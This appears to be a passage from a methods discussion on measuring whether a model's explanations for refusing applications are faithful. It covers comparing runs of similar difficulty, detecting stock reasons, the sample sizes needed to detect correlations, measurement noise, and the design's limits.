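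The share of baseline runs that reach the most common verdict is a rough measure of an application's difficulty, so the evaluator can compare consistent and inconsistent cases of similar difficulty. Comparing explanations of the same application controls for difficulty completely. For example, when nine explanations agree and a tenth differs, the evaluator can test whether the tenth is usually less faithful. Neither difficulty nor the application's fields can explain a difference in faithfulness, because both are the same for all ten.

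To detect stock reasons, the evaluator can separately score each explanation against the influences measured on other refused applications. If the explanation fits those equally well, it describes what usually matters to the model and gives no information about this applicant.

Two hundred cases give about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, while a correlation of 0.1 would require about 780 cases for the same chance. Measurement noise makes a real correlation look smaller. In the earlier example, where true consistency varied between applications with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 83% of the variance in ten-run scores reflected real differences. If 50% of the variance in faithfulness scores reflected real differences, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.19.

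The evaluator should repeat the analysis with other measures of faithfulness, in case the result depends on the measure. The method of Matton and colleagues would work here because it estimates the effect of each concept in a single case. The prediction test of Mayne and colleagues is harder to apply to single cases. Explanations raised observers' accuracy by only 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points on average, so estimating the gain for one case would take many related inputs.

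The design works only for models that decide before they explain. If a model reasons first, the measured influences are averages over runs that may have reached the verdict in different ways. An explanation could then be faithful to its own run but match the average poorly. The evaluator would also need to test several models, since the correlations in Da and colleagues' study were positive for some models and negative for others.
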